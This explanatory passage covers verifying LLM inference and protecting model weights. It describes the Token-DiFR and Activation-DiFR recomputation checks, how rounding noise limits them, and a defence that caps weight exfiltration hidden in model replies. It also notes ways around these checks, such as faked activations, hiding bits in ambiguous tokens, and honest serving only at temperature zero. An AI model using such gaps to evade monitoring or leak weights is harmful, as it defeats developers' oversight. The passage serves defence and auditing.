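An enclave is only one part of protecting a model's weights, since thieves can also target backups, staff accounts and development systems. In 2024 the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, which classify a developer's defences by the attackers they would probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them as follows:

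| Level | Attackers that the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The security levels apply to everything that could give access to the weights, so buying confidential GPUs is not enough to put a developer at a particular level. The same weights could be at SL4 in one company's data centre and at SL1 on a contractor's server, because the levels do not measure anything about the model.

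This protection ends once someone has a decrypted copy of the weights. The enclave controls who receives the decryption key, but the decrypted weights run on ordinary GPUs without attestation, and the developer cannot withdraw them. An enclave also does not prevent distillation, because the student model learns from replies that customers are supposed to receive.

### Recomputing replies with the same random numbers

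Someone who does not trust the hardware can check a service by recomputing its replies. This matters most for open-weight models, which many companies serve with varying quality. *DiFR* cites an evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2 in which some companies' use of software tools matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time.

Token-DiFR, the paper's main method, gives both systems the same random seed, so that the verifier can compare their choices token by token. Many serving programs add random noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total,

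z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i,

where ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. If the noise has a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, this gives each token the same chance of selection as ordinary sampling.

The verifier runs the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, generates the same noise from the seed, and gives each token the score

δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(provider's token).

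The score is zero if the two systems chose the same token. Suppose that, in the verifier's calculation, "grey" has a logit of 12.0 and noise of 0.4, while "overcast" has a logit of 11.2 and noise of 1.7. At a temperature of one, the totals are 12.4 and 12.9, so the verifier chooses "overcast". A provider that returned "grey" would get a score of 0.5, which is much more than rounding usually causes. If the totals had been 12.87 and 12.90, the score would be 0.03, and rounding would be a plausible explanation.

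With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from the 16-bit originals within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 99.9%. Users could therefore use it to detect when a service has replaced the model they chose with a compressed copy, which may refuse different requests.

Checking a reply takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together. This is typically three to five times as efficient as producing them one at a time. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of replies, because a misconfigured service makes the same kind of error throughout.

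The method can detect faults as well as dishonesty. In one test, a simulated bug made the sampler choose 1% of tokens at random from the 2 or 32 most likely candidates, ignoring the model's probabilities. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug also affected sampling.

### How rounding noise limits the check

Different chips and batch sizes round differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small disagreements. How small a change it can detect depends on the size of this honest noise. If the scores of individual tokens vary with standard deviation s, the average of n scores has a standard error of about s/√n. To detect a change that raises the average by d, with a margin of k standard errors, the verifier needs about

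n = (ks / d)²

tokens. A change one third as large takes nine times as many tokens, or 2,700 instead of 300. This fits the results reasonably well. *DiFR* typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a provider had stored the key–value cache in 8 bits, a much milder change than 4-bit weights.

Checking more tokens may not reveal a change if the verifier accepts several types of GPU, because the average scores of those GPUs can differ by more than the change affects the score. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier accepted both A100 and H200 GPUs. A few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier and provider used the same type of GPU and the same software. Giving more weight to rare, large disagreements also helped.

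One legitimate program for running this model differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left that program out of their main baseline because accepting it would have hidden changes of that size. Other verifiers might reasonably accept it, so verifiers and providers need to agree in advance on which systems count as correct.

Batch-invariant kernels could remove most of this difficulty. If both sides use them with the same software on the same type of GPU, the verifier can require an exact match. This makes reproducible arithmetic useful for security as well as debugging.

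Comparing activations makes the check more sensitive, because activations differ slightly even when the chosen tokens match. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies its activations a by a random matrix P, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few, and sends the result with the reply. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and computes the distance

|Pa − Pâ|.

Comparing the provider's activations with those of the correct model detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. This method does not require a shared seed, but it does not check the sampler, so a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and send matching activations. A provider that quantized to save money would gain little from doing this, because it would still have to run the full model.

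### Limiting leaks through ordinary replies

Rinberg and colleagues use the same idea to protect a company's weights from theft. They consider an attacker who has taken over a server and tries to hide the weights in the model's replies, which have to leave the data centre anyway. The defence has three parts:

1. A gateway records every request, reply and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server recomputes a random sample of the replies.
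3. Security staff investigate if the tokens differ too much from what the model should have produced.

The attacker then has to use replies that the real model could have given with that seed. Hidden information has to fit within the small variations that rounding can cause, because the verifier accepts no other differences.

By a simplified calculation, this cuts the information a token can carry from 17 bits to an average of about 0.02 bits. A free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens can carry log₂(131,072) = 17 bits. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens, usually between two candidates, and a choice between two carries one bit.

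The measured limit was less strict, because a practical verifier has to accept some other unusual tokens to avoid false alarms. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the defence cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5% of the original amount. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would therefore take over 200 days instead of one. By then, staff might have discovered the intruder, or the model might be out of date.

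An attacker who tried to go faster would probably be caught even if the company checked very few replies. A terabyte would fill 500 million replies of two kilobytes each. Checking one in 100,000 would send about 5,000 of them to the verifier.

This defence requires a verifier, a record of the traffic and a sampling method that the attacker cannot influence, but it does not require an enclave. It covers only replies, so it does not stop someone who steals a storage device or finds another route out of the data centre.

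### Proofs, recomputation and statistical tests

Cryptographic proofs give the strongest evidence of what is running. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider produces a mathematical certificate that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. The customer can check the certificate without repeating the calculation or trusting the provider's hardware.

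These proofs are too slow to be practical for now. *DiFR* cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from Llama 2 7B. Another takes 803 seconds per token for the 13B version. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days, not counting preparation.

Statistical tests are much easier to use but give weaker evidence. The test from *Model Equality Testing* compares distributions of replies, so it cannot show whether any particular reply is correct. Such tests can also miss small changes. According to *DiFR*, a test that ranks the service's tokens among the reference model's choices used about 100 reference replies per prompt but could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. Token-DiFR could do so within a few thousand tokens.

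| Method | Main cost | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 1–8% of throughput on well-configured GPUs | Which software a device loaded | Fails if someone extracts the hardware's keys |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes of computing per token | That the calculation for a reply was correct | Far too slow for ordinary use |
| Token-DiFR | Recomputing a sample of replies | That tokens match the model and seed, within rounding | Needs the weights and the provider's seed |
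| Activation-DiFR | Recomputing a sample and sending extra data | That the model's internal calculation matches | Does not check the sampler |
| Statistical test | Many replies from a trusted copy | That replies have a similar distribution | Can miss small changes |

Providers of open-weight models could make recomputation much easier by letting customers set the seed and by publishing their sampling code. Without this, customers can still check replies at temperature zero, which requires no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only for those requests.

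Customers of closed models such as Claude cannot use Token-DiFR because they do not have the weights. The developer can use it to check its own servers or the cloud companies that serve the model on its behalf, and could let an independent auditor do the same. Without such an audit, customers have to rely on attestation, whose guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the server.
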